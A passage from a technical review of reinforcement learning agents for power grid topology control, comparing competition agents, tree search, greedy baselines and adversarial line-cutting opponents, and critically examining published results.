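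The agent's network is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points of the grid and so takes account of how they are linked. It acts only above its threshold, so the time between two decisions varies. If the next decision comes after k steps, the action value becomes

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + ... + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × V(s′) ]

With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an action that keeps the grid calm for ten steps earns a discounted total of about 6.5 before the agent has to decide again. Yoon and colleagues trained the agent more often on difficult scenarios, such as those where the do-nothing agent failed early. The agent won its competition, but Marot and colleagues write that the approach did not do well at NeurIPS 2020, where the team took little active part.

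### Learning which actions to simulate

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) describes Baidu's agent, which won both tracks at NeurIPS 2020. The agent's network only has to produce a good shortlist. It assigns a probability to each action in the agent's action set, and the agent simulates the 100 most probable. The agent then discards any that break the rules and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading ratio.

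The number of candidates determines how much the network affects the agent's choice of action. With one candidate, the agent would be an ordinary policy network that takes its first choice. If every action were a candidate, the agent would be a greedy agent, and the network would make no difference.

Ordinary training works out how a small change to each weight in the network would affect the result, but the selection by simulation blocks that calculation. The team therefore used evolution strategies, a method that needs only the final result. It makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each, runs the copies through whole scenarios, and moves the original towards the copies that did well:

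θ ← θ + α × (1 / nσ) × Σᵢ Rᵢ × εᵢ

Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of copies, εᵢ for the random noise in copy i, σ for the size of that noise and Rᵢ for the total reward copy i earned. Suppose two copies differ from the original in a single weight, which is slightly higher in the first and slightly lower in the second. If the first survives 1,500 steps and the second 900, the update raises that weight.

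The simulation step always selects the action that gives the lowest loading at the next step, so the neural network can improve long-term results only by keeping short-sighted actions off the shortlist. This appears to have helped considerably. Marot and colleagues report that the evolutionary training the team introduced late in the competition improved its score by 10 points. Training took 30 minutes on 500 processor cores.

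Huawei's team came second on the robustness track with a method in four stages, called Teacher, Tutor, Junior and Senior.

1. The Teacher is a greedy agent that searches the full list. The team kept 208 of the actions it used.
2. The Tutor is also greedy but searches only those 208. It scored about 40 to 45 points.
3. The Junior is a neural network that learns to copy the Tutor's choices. It scored about 40.
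4. The Senior starts with the Junior's weights and trains further with PPO. It scored close to 50 during development and 46.89 in the final ranking.

The Senior's reward at each step is 2 − ρ while the highest loading ratio ρ is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. When the busiest line goes from 94% to 96% of its capacity, the reward drops from 1.06 to 0.08. Finishing a scenario adds 500, and a game over subtracts 300.

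By these scores, reinforcement learning added roughly 7 to 10 points to a neural network trained only by imitation. But the Tutor, which had no neural network, had already reached most of the final score with a good list of actions and a simulator. The Senior scored only about 2 to 7 points higher than the Tutor in the final ranking.

### Looking several moves ahead

The tree search of Dorfer and colleagues, which adapts AlphaZero, looks beyond the next step. At each branching point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest value of

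Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the action's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N(s) is the total number of visits to the branching point, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a point ten times. It has tried one action nine times, with an average result of 0.6 and a network probability of 0.5, and another action once, with an average result of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.3. The first action scores 0.76 and the second 0.97, so the search looks further into the second even though its average result is worse.

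The original AlphaZero, which played board games, used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its practice games. Dorfer and colleagues used 64 processor cores and one graphics processor, largely because of four changes.

- The tree contains only critical states, in which the highest loading is above 98%. Calm periods between them pass without branching.
- The search stops early once it has found enough actions that lead to a lasting calm period.
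- No network estimates the value of a new branch. The agent assumes that the current reward will continue, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.8 a new branch starts at 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. A learned estimate took more training and did worse.
- The agent picks the action that leads to the longest survival anywhere in the tree. AlphaZero picks the one it has visited most.

The policy network then trains on the chosen actions, which makes later searches shorter. If switching cannot solve the problem, a separate controller tries redispatching. If that also fails, it tries combining redispatching with each of the five best switching actions. Dorfer and colleagues report that their switching agent reduced the average amount of redispatching needed by 60%.

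Forecasts become less reliable further ahead, so a sequence of actions that keeps the grid running for a whole day in the search may not do so when the agent carries it out.

### Rivals without a neural network

Agents that used no machine learning did well in these competitions. The runner-up on the adaptability track at NeurIPS 2020 was an expert system that simulated switching actions from an ordered list of 200. It scored 49.32, while Baidu's winning agent scored 51.06. A similar system came fifth on the robustness track with 41.38. Marot and colleagues note that these results limit how much machine learning can have added.

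Later editions had similar results. In 2021 the second-placed agent simulated all of Huawei's 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and took the one that left the lowest loading. In 2022 the second-placed agent combined a greedy search over 314 actions with an optimiser for generator output. Its designers had also tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results. The third-placed agent picked the best of 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatching, drawn each time the grid was in danger instead of taken from a fixed list.

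Learned agents nevertheless won every edition, and on the robustness track Baidu's agent beat the best system without a neural network by almost 18 points. Marot and colleagues think the strongest agents stood out because they had found robust sets of actions and learned to plan sequences of actions. An expert system that always takes the best next step cannot plan this way.

### How much each part contributes

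Competition results don't show how much of an agent's success comes from its neural network, because the teams changed many things at once. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built on the same grids, could not test the competition agents directly because they rely on different inputs and action lists, and their hand-written rules vary widely.

Van der Sar and colleagues therefore varied one design choice at a time, using PPO agents on the 14-substation grid without an opponent. They trained five neural networks for each design and tested them on scenarios held out of training. The activation threshold had a large effect. The next table shows the average results for five networks trained with a threshold of 0.95 and then run with various thresholds, without retraining.

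| Threshold during the test | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19.1% |
| 0.90 | 66.7% |
| 0.95 | 87.3% |
| 0.99 | 95.8% |
| Agent never acts | 20.9% |

The networks did slightly worse than an agent that never acts when the threshold was lowest, and came close to a perfect result when it was highest. The same networks were used throughout, and only the point at which a rule let them act was changed. Networks that were also trained with a low threshold still did poorly, surviving 45.0% of the steps when trained and run at 0.80. Van der Sar and colleagues observe that a high threshold leads to fewer pointless actions. An agent may therefore do well in large part because the rule often stops it from acting, and so from doing harm.

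They then combined the best settings into one agent, which they called Rainbow and which survived 96.9% of the steps. When they removed the improvements one at a time, the reduced versions survived between 95.2% and 98.7% of the steps. Some did better than the full agent, so it is hard to say which improvements mattered.

None of these agents beat the greedy one, which simulated 133 actions each time a loading passed 0.95 and completed every scenario. But the greedy agent was slower, taking 370 milliseconds per decision compared with about 2 for the PPO networks. On this small grid, training mainly produced a faster approximation of what the simulator could already do.

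In August 2026 Zetto and colleagues published their tests on the same grid. Their strong reactive agent, a version of Rainbow, survived 91.8% of the steps, compared with 98.4% for the best tree search. The tree search was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 515 steps across scenarios, compared with 1,372 for Rainbow. A version of Huawei's four-stage method survived 51.2% of the steps, and a basic Q-learning agent survived 1.1%, less than the 10.5% for doing nothing.

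Zetto and colleagues say they tested Rainbow and the tree search on a held-out tenth of 1,004 scenarios, but the caption to their results refers to 101 "training chronics". The caption probably means the held-out scenarios, since a tenth of 1,004 is about 100, but the wording is ambiguous. The figures for these agents are also averages of the best result from each of four training runs, which makes them look a little better than a typical trained agent would. The paper has no greedy agent for comparison. Van der Sar and colleagues' greedy agent completed every scenario, but their scenarios or settings were probably easier, because an agent that did nothing survived twice as many steps in their tests as in Zetto and colleagues', and Rainbow also did better. Whether tree search beats greedy simulation on this grid remains open.

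Zetto and colleagues also tested how much information the agent needs. Line loadings alone gave the fastest and steadiest learning and the best peak result, at 7,340 of 8,064 steps. The full set of measurements gave 7,287. That difference is small, and what seems to be the same basic design varied by more, scoring 7,250, 7,340 and 7,486 in different parts of the paper. Van der Sar and colleagues found a larger benefit for PPO, where loadings alone raised survival from 87.3% to 96.0%, but another set of inputs did better when they changed the training settings. The evidence that extra measurements did not help much is stronger than the evidence that they do harm.

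The choice of reward mattered more for tree search. The search reached 7,937 steps with the simple survival reward, but only 4,484 with a mixture of costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the reference topology. It learned fastest and most steadily when it could choose from all 203 distinct actions. Zetto and colleagues suggest that stricter filters, which shortened the list of actions, removed unusual arrangements that the search needed in emergencies.

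In their most informative test, Zetto and colleagues ran the search without guidance from the network. It peaked at 7,220 steps, almost the same as the 7,250 with guidance, and needed less training to get there. They conclude that search and physics-based rules may matter more in grid control than the learned policy. That is plausible for a grid with 203 actions. With tens of thousands, an unguided search would spend most of its time on useless branches, so a network that directs it to promising actions should help more.

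### Predicting what the simulator would show

If simulation does so much of the work, a network could learn to predict its results. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a graph neural network to estimate the highest loading ratio one step after any given action. They call this estimate the action's risk. It gives each action a prior probability, meaning one that the agent starts from before its policy network has any say:

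p(a) ∝ exp(−risk(a) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the prior favours low-risk actions. With τ = 0.1, an action that would leave the busiest line at 80% of its capacity is about seven times as likely as one that would leave it at 100%. The agent keeps the actions with the lowest predicted risks, up to 512 on the larger grids. A PPO network then chooses among these, using its own scores with the same risk estimates added.

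The risk network is in effect a learned version of the table for the four-line substation. Unlike a network that only proposes good actions, it has to predict the loading after harmful actions as well as helpful ones. What it learns is still limited, because it predicts only one step ahead and was trained only on grids already under stress.

Dogoulis and Cordy tested the agent on three grids, with five unseen weeks for each. The best reference agent was the greedy one on the two smaller grids. On the largest, it was a version of La Javaness's 2023 agent that could only switch.

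| Grid | Steps survived: PPO alone | With risk estimates | Best reference agent | Time per step: with risk estimates | Best reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 1,391 | 1,774 | – | 0.92 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 113 | 435 | 718 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

On the smallest grid, both the agent and the greedy agent finished every week. On the 36-substation grid, the agent earned 94.6% of the greedy agent's reward and was about 200 times faster. The greedy agent took 184 milliseconds per step, which would have been far too slow for the NeurIPS 2020 competition's average limit of 37 milliseconds, although the computers differed.

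The 118-substation grid was much harder, partly because it included an opponent. Risk estimates nearly quadrupled PPO's survival time, but La Javaness's agent, with its specially prepared list and safety rules, lasted longer, though it survived little more than a third of the week on average. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap between the two to their agent being limited to one switching action at a time, while the grid's rules allow several.

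## What changed when an opponent began cutting lines?

In the first two competitions, agents lost lines only through planned maintenance or because they failed to relieve an overload. The robustness track at NeurIPS 2020 added sudden losses, which N-1 security guards against. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the program that caused these losses and ask whether training against it made agents more robust.

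Training against an opponent was meant to save computing time. Control rooms simulate the loss of each grid element in advance. They are moving from running these checks every three hours to every 15 minutes, which leaves too little time to simulate every loss. An agent trained on many such losses might learn to keep the grid secure without simulating them all again.

### One cut a day

The opponent observes the same grid as the agent and either cuts a line or does nothing. In principle, it could look for the policy that minimises the agent's total reward, while the agent looks for the one that maximises it. An agent that withstood the best possible opponent would withstand every weaker one too. But a competition needs the same opponent for everybody, so Omnes and colleagues wrote one with fixed rules.

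- It cuts one line at a time, and the line stays out for four hours.
- It strikes once in every 24 hours, at a random time.
- It can cut only ten of the grid's 59 lines. Maintenance also takes these ten out of service, so the agents had already met their absence.

An agent that lasts a whole week therefore faces seven cuts and spends 28 of the 168 hours with a line missing. The opponent chooses the line at random, with probability

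P(i) = (ρᵢ / αᵢ) / Σⱼ (ρⱼ / αⱼ)

where ρᵢ is the line's loading ratio at that moment and αᵢ is its average loading ratio over time. Suppose it can cut only three lines.

| Line | Loading now | Average loading | Loading ÷ average | Chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

Line X is closest to its limit, but the opponent is most likely to cut line Y because Y is carrying twice its usual load. If the opponent used the loading ratio alone, it would choose X 53% of the time, and X would remain the most likely target on most other days. Marot and colleagues describe the opponent as disconnecting one of the most loaded lines, but the formula favours lines whose load is high compared with their usual load.

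Dividing by the average spreads the cuts over the ten lines. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also fairly even, and they wrote the opponent's ideal aim as minimising

E[ Σₜ Rₜ + μ × δ ]

Here Rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, δ is the largest difference in the number of cuts between any two lines, and μ sets the weight given to spreading cuts evenly. Seven cuts to the same line in a week would give δ = 7, while one cut to each of seven lines would give δ = 1.

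They wanted the attacks spread evenly across the ten lines because real failures do not all hit the same line, and because entrants could have predicted an opponent that always chose the most damaging cut. An agent trained against such an opponent might have learned to protect one line and neglect the other nine.

However, tests against this opponent reveal little about the worst case, because it is as likely to strike in the middle of the night as at the evening peak and often picks a line that the grid can spare. An agent that survived all 24 test weeks would face 168 cuts, or about 17 for each line. Omnes and colleagues also considered training an opponent, as later researchers did, but they would have needed reliable and varied agents for it to train against.

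### The same agents with and without the cuts

Omnes and colleagues ran three agents from the robustness track and one strong agent from the earlier 2020 competition on both tasks. They also ran two simple agents for comparison. The two competitions used the same grid, and the researchers say the opponent was the only major difference.

| Agent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Difference |
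|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner of the robustness track | 71.2 | 61.1 | −10.2 |
| Huawei, second place | 64.0 | 52.4 | −11.6 |
| State Grid of China, third place | 73.7 | 45.0 | −28.7 |
| Agent from the earlier competition | 58.2 | 19.1 | −39.1 |
| Only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 | −15.0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing scores 0 in both columns by definition. It presumably fails sooner when the opponent cuts lines, so the same survival time earns more points with the opponent than without it. If so, the differences in score understate how much sooner the other agents failed when facing the opponent.

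The agent from the earlier competition had never trained against the opponent, and it lost two thirds of its score when the opponent cut lines. Marot and colleagues add that this agent also came from Baidu, which makes it more informative to compare with Baidu's later agent. The later agent scored 13 points higher without cuts and 42 points higher with them. General improvements in the months between might explain the 13-point gain, but something must have helped specifically when lines went out.

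That something may have been training with the opponent, but it may also have been redispatching, which agents could not use in the earlier competition. Marot and colleagues think redispatching was probably necessary in the hardest scenarios, especially on the robustness track. An agent designed without it would have been at a disadvantage even if it had trained with the opponent.

Omnes and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion for a different reason, which is that they had only one strong agent from the competition without an opponent. The State Grid agent also shows that access to the opponent during training was not enough. It had the best score of all without line cuts but lost almost 29 points with them.

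Small differences in these scores mean little. Huawei's agent earned 46.9 points in the official ranking, 5.5 fewer than in this comparison. The other two NeurIPS agents' scores each differed by less than 2 points between the official ranking and this comparison.

### Scoring the grid before anything fails

A competition score cannot show whether an agent survived a cut because it had prepared the grid or because it reacted well. Omnes and colleagues therefore devised a measure of preparation alone, the N-1 reward. At every step they simulated cutting each of the ten lines in turn and checked for overloads, before the agent had any chance to respond. A cut scores S = 1 if no line would be overloaded and S = 0 otherwise. They ranked the cuts from worst to best and added up the weighted scores:

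R = Σⱼ wⱼ × Sⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ × (j − 1) / (n − 1))

The worst cut has rank j = 1 and a weight of 1, and n is the number of lines. The constant λ determines how quickly the weights fall. Omnes and colleagues set it so that the worst fifth of the cuts, or the worst two if there are ten lines, carries 95% of the total weight.

Since each cut scores either 0 or 1, the result depends only on how many cuts would cause an overload. The table shows this result as a share of the maximum and compares it with two older methods, one that weights all cuts equally and one that uses only the worst cut.

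| Cuts that would cause an overload | Equal weights | N-1 reward | Worst cut only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 10 | 90% | 22% | 0% |
| 2 of 10 | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 70% | 1% | 0% |

If all line cuts are weighted equally, a grid with one fatal weakness gets a nearly perfect score. If only the worst cut counts, an agent gets no credit for reducing the grid's weak points from three to one. The N-1 reward avoids both problems, but it counts a 1% overload the same as one that would start a cascade.

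Omnes and colleagues then ran the agents through the 24 test weeks with the opponent switched off. Baidu's winning agent had the highest N-1 reward at all times of the week and in almost every scenario. Cutting any one of the ten lines was less likely to cause an overload on its grid than on that of the agent that only reconnects lines. The agent from the earlier competition did slightly worse than all the others in almost every scenario. In several weeks of heavy demand, no agent kept the grid secure for long.

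Except on some nights, Huawei's agent earned an N-1 reward hardly better than that of the agent that only reconnects lines. With the opponent, however, Huawei's agent scored 52.4 points and the simpler agent scored 10.8. Since the two agents' grids were about equally vulnerable before a cut, most of the gap probably came from what Huawei's agent did afterwards. Omnes and colleagues take the same view of the second- and third-placed agents, though they left measuring repair to future work.

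An agent can also look better prepared for line cuts simply because it relieves ordinary overloads faster. If a line is already overloaded, nearly every simulated cut will leave an overload somewhere, and the N-1 reward falls almost to zero. Faster relief could explain part of the winner's lead over the agent that only reconnects lines, which cannot relieve an overload by rearranging substations. It is less likely to explain the winner's lead over the other strong agents.

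### Preparing and repairing are different skills

Suppose the load at the four-line substation is 136 MW and all four lines share one busbar, so C and D carry 68 MW each. If C fails, D carries the whole 136 MW, or 105% of its limit. The agent then has two steps to repair the overload before protection disconnects D. It can cut the output of the two power stations by 6 MW and buy the difference from generators on the other side.

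If D fails instead, C is left at 194% of its limit. Some versions of the game disconnect a line as soon as its flow passes 150%, which leaves no time for a repair, so the agent would have had to act before the failure. To prevent any overload, it would have had to limit the combined flow on C and D to 70 MW and buy 66 MW elsewhere for as long as the danger lasted.

Preparing for a line failure costs money all day, but repair does so only when a line fails. The opponent makes one cut a day, spread over ten lines, so an agent that is good at repair can leave the grid insecure most of the time and still score well.

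Repairing the grid and preparing it for failures also require different knowledge. An agent making repairs can see which line is missing and has to know what will relieve the overload, much of which it can learn from the simulator. It doesn't need to know in advance which loss would be worst. To prepare the grid, it has to favor some arrangements over others because of failures that haven't happened yet.

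Even an agent that prepares well may not know which line is the weak point. If the opponent strikes in a given step with probability p, and chooses line i with probability P(i), the value of a state is roughly

V(s) = r + γ × [ (1 − p) × V(s′) + p × Σᵢ P(i) × V(s′ without i) ]

The sum combines the consequences of all ten cuts, so an agent can learn from it that one arrangement is safer than another without separately estimating what each cut would do. Baidu's evolutionary training used only the total reward from whole scenarios, which blends the effects of the cuts even further. Information about each line is also sparse, because with one cut in 288 steps and ten possible targets, a particular line is cut about once in 2,880 steps, or ten days.

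Activation thresholds also limit preparation. Huawei's agent considered switching only when a line reached 99.9% of its capacity, so it could not rearrange a calm grid that one failure would overload. Baidu's agent usually waited until it predicted an overload, so its better preparation must have come from how it relieved overloads, adjusted generators or restored the reference topology afterwards. The State Grid agent also restored the reference topology, according to van der Sar and colleagues, but its N-1 reward was disappointing, so restoring the topology cannot by itself explain Baidu's winning result.

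Baidu's agent was also the best at recovering from cuts. In one test week, the opponent cut an important high-voltage line at six in the morning, while demand was rising. Marot and colleagues report that the agent took 20 actions across seven substations during the four-hour cut, some in sequences of three to five. They call some of these sequences superhuman, because human operators find combinations of more than three actions hard to study. The agent failed soon afterwards, when the opponent made another cut that a person could probably have handled.

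Some later designers trained their agents directly to prepare for line losses. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a successor to Huawei's agent that learned partly from an "N-1 Teacher", a program that simulates each action together with the loss of each line on a list and picks the action that leaves the grid most secure. The agent's list of actions grew from 208 to 508, and its score rose from 46.89 to 49.12. The designers also added a return to the reference topology and improved the code, so the teacher may account for only part of that small gain. La Javaness's 2023 agent combined three teachers, for ordinary overloads, attacks and N-1 security.

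Another successor, called HUGO, kept a list of whole-grid arrangements that had proved safe and began moving towards one of them before the grid became critical. On the 118-substation grid with an opponent, it survived an average of 1,436 steps, compared with 1,160 for its predecessor.

Preparing for a lost line also takes more switching. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* compares a greedy agent with one that looks for N-1 secure arrangements on the 14-substation grid. The greedy agent took 25,843 actions, and 7.5% of them led straight to another action. The N-1 agent took 51,716 actions, and 36.4% of them did.

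### A harsher opponent on a smaller grid

Several later studies also used opponents with fixed rules. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) used one that cut a line twice a day for four hours each time, choosing from five lines of the 14-substation grid with equal probability. A line was missing for a third of the time, twice the share at NeurIPS 2020. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also used an opponent that chose lines at random from a set list, with a pause between attacks.

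Van der Sar and colleagues used Manczak and colleagues' settings and tested each design choice with and without line cuts. Their scenarios lasted four weeks. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Agent | Steps survived without opponent | Steps survived with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| PPO, trained without cuts | 87.3% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with cuts | 57.9% | 5.7% |
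| Rainbow, trained with cuts | – | 8.6% |
| Greedy, 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% |
| Greedy, 9 actions | 52.1% | 9.9% |

No agent finished a scenario when the opponent was cutting lines. The PPO agent that had trained without cuts lasted about 32 hours on average, and most of its variants also survived less than 5% of the steps. Rainbow, the best of the trained agents, lasted about 58 hours. The greedy agent with nine actions lasted about 67 hours. It outperformed the greedy agent with 133 actions only when lines were cut, so a set of actions that works well on an undisturbed grid may work poorly on one under attack.

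These tests isolate the effect of training with an opponent better than the 2020 comparison did, because both PPO agents had the same basic design. The agent trained with line cuts scored one percentage point higher on survival when lines were being cut and 29 points lower when they were not. The agents also differed in some training settings, which may explain part of that loss. Five times as much training brought no clear improvement.

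A fixed rule that reconnects lines as soon as possible helped more than training with the opponent did. When van der Sar and colleagues removed the rule, survival fell from 4.7% to 2.4% for the PPO agent trained without line cuts, and from 5.7% to 2.5% for the one trained with them.

The researchers had expected an opponent to make acting earlier worthwhile, but agents that trained and ran with a threshold of 0.99 had the highest survival, at 7.0%, compared with 1.7% at a threshold of 0.80. HUGO benefited from acting early, but it had a list of proven arrangements to aim for.

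The survival figures are low partly because the task was hard. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the opponent's settings were too severe, and they recommend repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. Manczak and colleagues got much better results with the same pattern of cuts. With cuts, their agents needed five to ten times as many training scenarios before they stopped improving, but still earned about half the reward they earned without cuts. They used an older version of the grid with different line limits, so the low figures in the later tests are not due to the learning method alone.

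Which lines are lost matters just as much. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, a greedy agent completed more than 96% of days when certain high-voltage lines were out of service. For most low-voltage lines, losing that line alone made the agent fail on almost every day.

Luck in training also had a large effect. The best agent in Manczak and colleagues' tests with line cuts used one network to choose a substation and another to choose its arrangement. Training runs of this design split into two groups, producing some of the best agents in the study and some of the worst.

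### Why would an agent do better when more lines fail?

*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) reports a far more optimistic result on a 14-substation grid. The agent has two PPO policies, one for ordinary conditions and one that takes over when any line's loading passes a threshold. Peter and Korkali raised the load on the grid by 25%, removed one to five lines at the start, and let an opponent act at every step. They tested every possible set of initial failures, from 20 sets of one line to 15,504 sets of five.

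| Lines removed at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result with the agent | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |
| Average result without an agent | 70.20 | 37.45 | 15.28 | 4.56 | 0.93 |

Without an agent, the result gets worse as more lines fail. With the agent, it improves, and the largest gain comes between one failure and two. Peter and Korkali say that the agent adjusts to the initial failures and so performs consistently. That might explain a steady result, but they give no reason for the improvement.

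The grid's layout makes the figures harder to believe. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the standard 14-substation grid has one line whose loss cuts off part of the grid, which ends the game under the usual rules. One in 20 single failures and a quarter of the sets of five include that line. If results are scored from 0 to 100 and these cases score close to zero, the average cannot be much higher than the limits below.

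| Lines removed at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible average | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Average result with the agent | 95.10 | 98.97 | 99.05 | 99.13 | 99.11 |

The result for one failure matches the limit almost exactly. The results for more than one failure all exceed it, by a margin that grows with the number of failures. Something other than skill probably changed when the experiment removed more than one line. Grid2Op normally allows only one line switch per step, so it may have rejected the order to remove several lines when the agent was running. Alternatively, the agent may have reconnected the lines before their loss did any harm, or the averages may leave out cases that failed immediately. These explanations are inferences from the numbers, and which is right cannot be determined from the published description.

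The published formula for the opponent has a similar problem. Under it, the opponent cuts every line loaded above a threshold or, if no line is above it, every line it is allowed to attack, which in this experiment was all 20. An agent that kept the loadings low would therefore lose the whole grid at the next step, so the program that produced these results cannot have followed the formula literally.

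Peter and Korkali compared their agent only with having no agent. A comparison with a simple program that reconnects lines whenever it can would also have been useful. If that program also scored about 99 after five failures, the result would come from the simulation's rules and would be little evidence of what the agent had learned.

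## Which switching actions matter most, and what do agents learn about them?

A high-leverage action is a single switching action that greatly changes the highest loading ratio on the grid, or the time the grid survives, for better or worse. Doing nothing in the same state gives a baseline for both:

loading leverage = ρmax(s, nothing) − ρmax(s, a)

survival leverage = T(s, a) − T(s, nothing)

Here ρmax is the highest loading ratio one step after the action, and T is the number of steps the grid then survives. Positive values mean the action helps. Survival leverage, like an action value, also depends on what the agent does next.

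### The same switch can help or harm

In the four-line substation, with all lines on one busbar at the start, the loading leverage of two possible splits grows with the load.

| Load | Highest loading if nothing changes | Joining A to D and B to C | Joining A to C and B to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 43% | +8 points | −21 points |
| 136 MW | 97% | +19 points | −49 points |
| 160 MW | 114% | +22 points | −57 points |

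Measured by survival leverage, however, a switch can do the most harm on a grid that is still within its limits. Suppose demand stays constant and nobody acts again. At 160 MW, the merged substation would fail after four steps anyway, so joining A to C, which makes it fail after two, shortens survival by only two steps. At 136 MW, the merged substation would last indefinitely, so the same mistake loses the rest of the scenario. Agents with high activation thresholds rarely train on grids that are within their limits.

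If the two power stations swap outputs while the load stays the same, the two splits swap effects, so the one that helped before now makes things worse. An action's effect also depends on the current topology. If A already shares a busbar with D, and B with C, ordering that arrangement again changes nothing.

The time of day matters because demand and solar output vary with it. For the 2019 competition, Marot and colleagues counted overloads in 50 month-long scenarios. Half the overloads occurred between 6 and 10 p.m., and almost a third between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. None occurred between 2 and 6 a.m., and fewer than 1% occurred on weekends.

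*RL2Grid* sampled topology actions in 72 hours of simulation and ranked them by how long the grid kept running. Its easiest task on the 14-substation grid gives agents the 50 highest-ranked of 209 actions. Because each rank averages over all the sampled situations, the ranking cannot show, for example, that an action helps in the evening but does harm at noon.

Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, scored actions separately in each state. They simulated all 2,030 actions on their list for the 118-substation grid whenever a line passed 90% of its capacity, and gave each action the score e = 1 − ρmax. Subtracting the score for doing nothing from this score gives the loading leverage. They then turned the scores into training labels that add up to 1:

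label(a) = exp(eₐ / τ) / Σ exp(eₐ′ / τ), with τ = 0.01

Suppose three actions would leave the busiest line at 80%, 81% and 90% of its capacity. Their labels are 73%, 27% and 0.003%. The network can learn from these that the first two actions are almost equally good, information that ordinary imitation learning loses by labeling only one action as correct. But an action that would leave the line at 150% also gets a label of practically zero, as the 90% action does, so the labels contain almost none of the information from the simulations about which actions are disastrous.

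The trained agent performed 17% better than the greedy expert that had supplied its examples. This may be because it had learned more about the alternatives, but the two agents also used different rules to choose actions. The expert took the action with the lowest predicted loading, while the trained agent went down its own ranking and took the first action that brought the loading below 90% in simulation.

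### A few substations do most of the work

The organisers of the NeurIPS 2020 competition analysed how the three best agents on the robustness track ran a grid with 36 substations over the 24 test weeks.

| Agent | Substation changes | Substations used | Longest sequence of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 299 | 18 | 6 |
| Huawei | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| State Grid of China | 296 | 16 | 15 |

The agents made only about 7 to 12 changes per test week. Marot and colleagues found that all three agents often made changes at the same three hub substations, while some other substations mattered to only one or two agents. More than 70% of each agent's sequences (over 80% for Huawei's) consisted of a single change, after which the agent went back to doing nothing. Baidu's agent used sequences of two or three changes more often, and the State Grid agent sometimes changed up to seven substations in one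 sequence.

Choosing hubs often doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned to prefer them. Most of the ways to rearrange one substation on this grid belong to a few big hubs, so an agent that picked legal actions at random would favour hubs too. To test for a learned preference, researchers would need to compare the agent's choices with the number of actions each hub had on the agent's shortened list.

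Usage was even more concentrated on the 14-substation grid. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* describes an agent trained only on the week with the worst overload. Its designers then had it attempt 1,000 different weeks, 14 to 40 times each. It completed 965 at least once, whereas 297 could be completed by doing nothing. For each week the agent completed, they examined the attempt with the highest reward.

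| Changes to the topology | Weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| One | 342 |
| Two | 602 |
| Three or four | 14 |

Seven substations had more than one permitted arrangement, but two of them accounted for nearly all the changes. In 953 of the 965 weeks, the agent needed only two particular splits, one at each of these substations, used separately or together.

When it used them depended on the week. The study measured this with topological entropy:

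H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the week that the grid spends in arrangement i. If the agent makes one change exactly halfway through the week, H is 0.69. In weeks when it changed only the more commonly used of the two substations, H ranged from 0.0043 to 0.69. The lower figure corresponds to spending just one of the week's 2,016 steps in one of the two arrangements. The agent had found a small set of remedies and applied them when a line came close to its limit.

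Without switching, every overload in the 1,000 weeks occurred on the same line, so the remedies were concentrated partly because of how people had set the line limits.

Six years later, an agent trained with a different algorithm favoured the same two substations on a slightly different version of the grid. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) recorded what a PPO agent chose when a line was above 85% of its capacity. The agent used 149 of its 219 actions at least once, but two dominated, with about 2,700 and 1,540 selections. Each of these rearranged a different one of the two substations.

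### Short lists and rare remedies

Every team at NeurIPS 2020 cut its list of actions from tens of thousands to at most 1,000, and the best teams still did well. But on the much smaller 14-substation grid, Zetto and colleagues' tree search learned more slowly and less steadily when filters cut its list from 203 actions to 142 or 82.

These results are compatible because most teams kept actions that had worked in simulation, while the filters apply a fixed rule that doesn't depend on whether an arrangement is useful.

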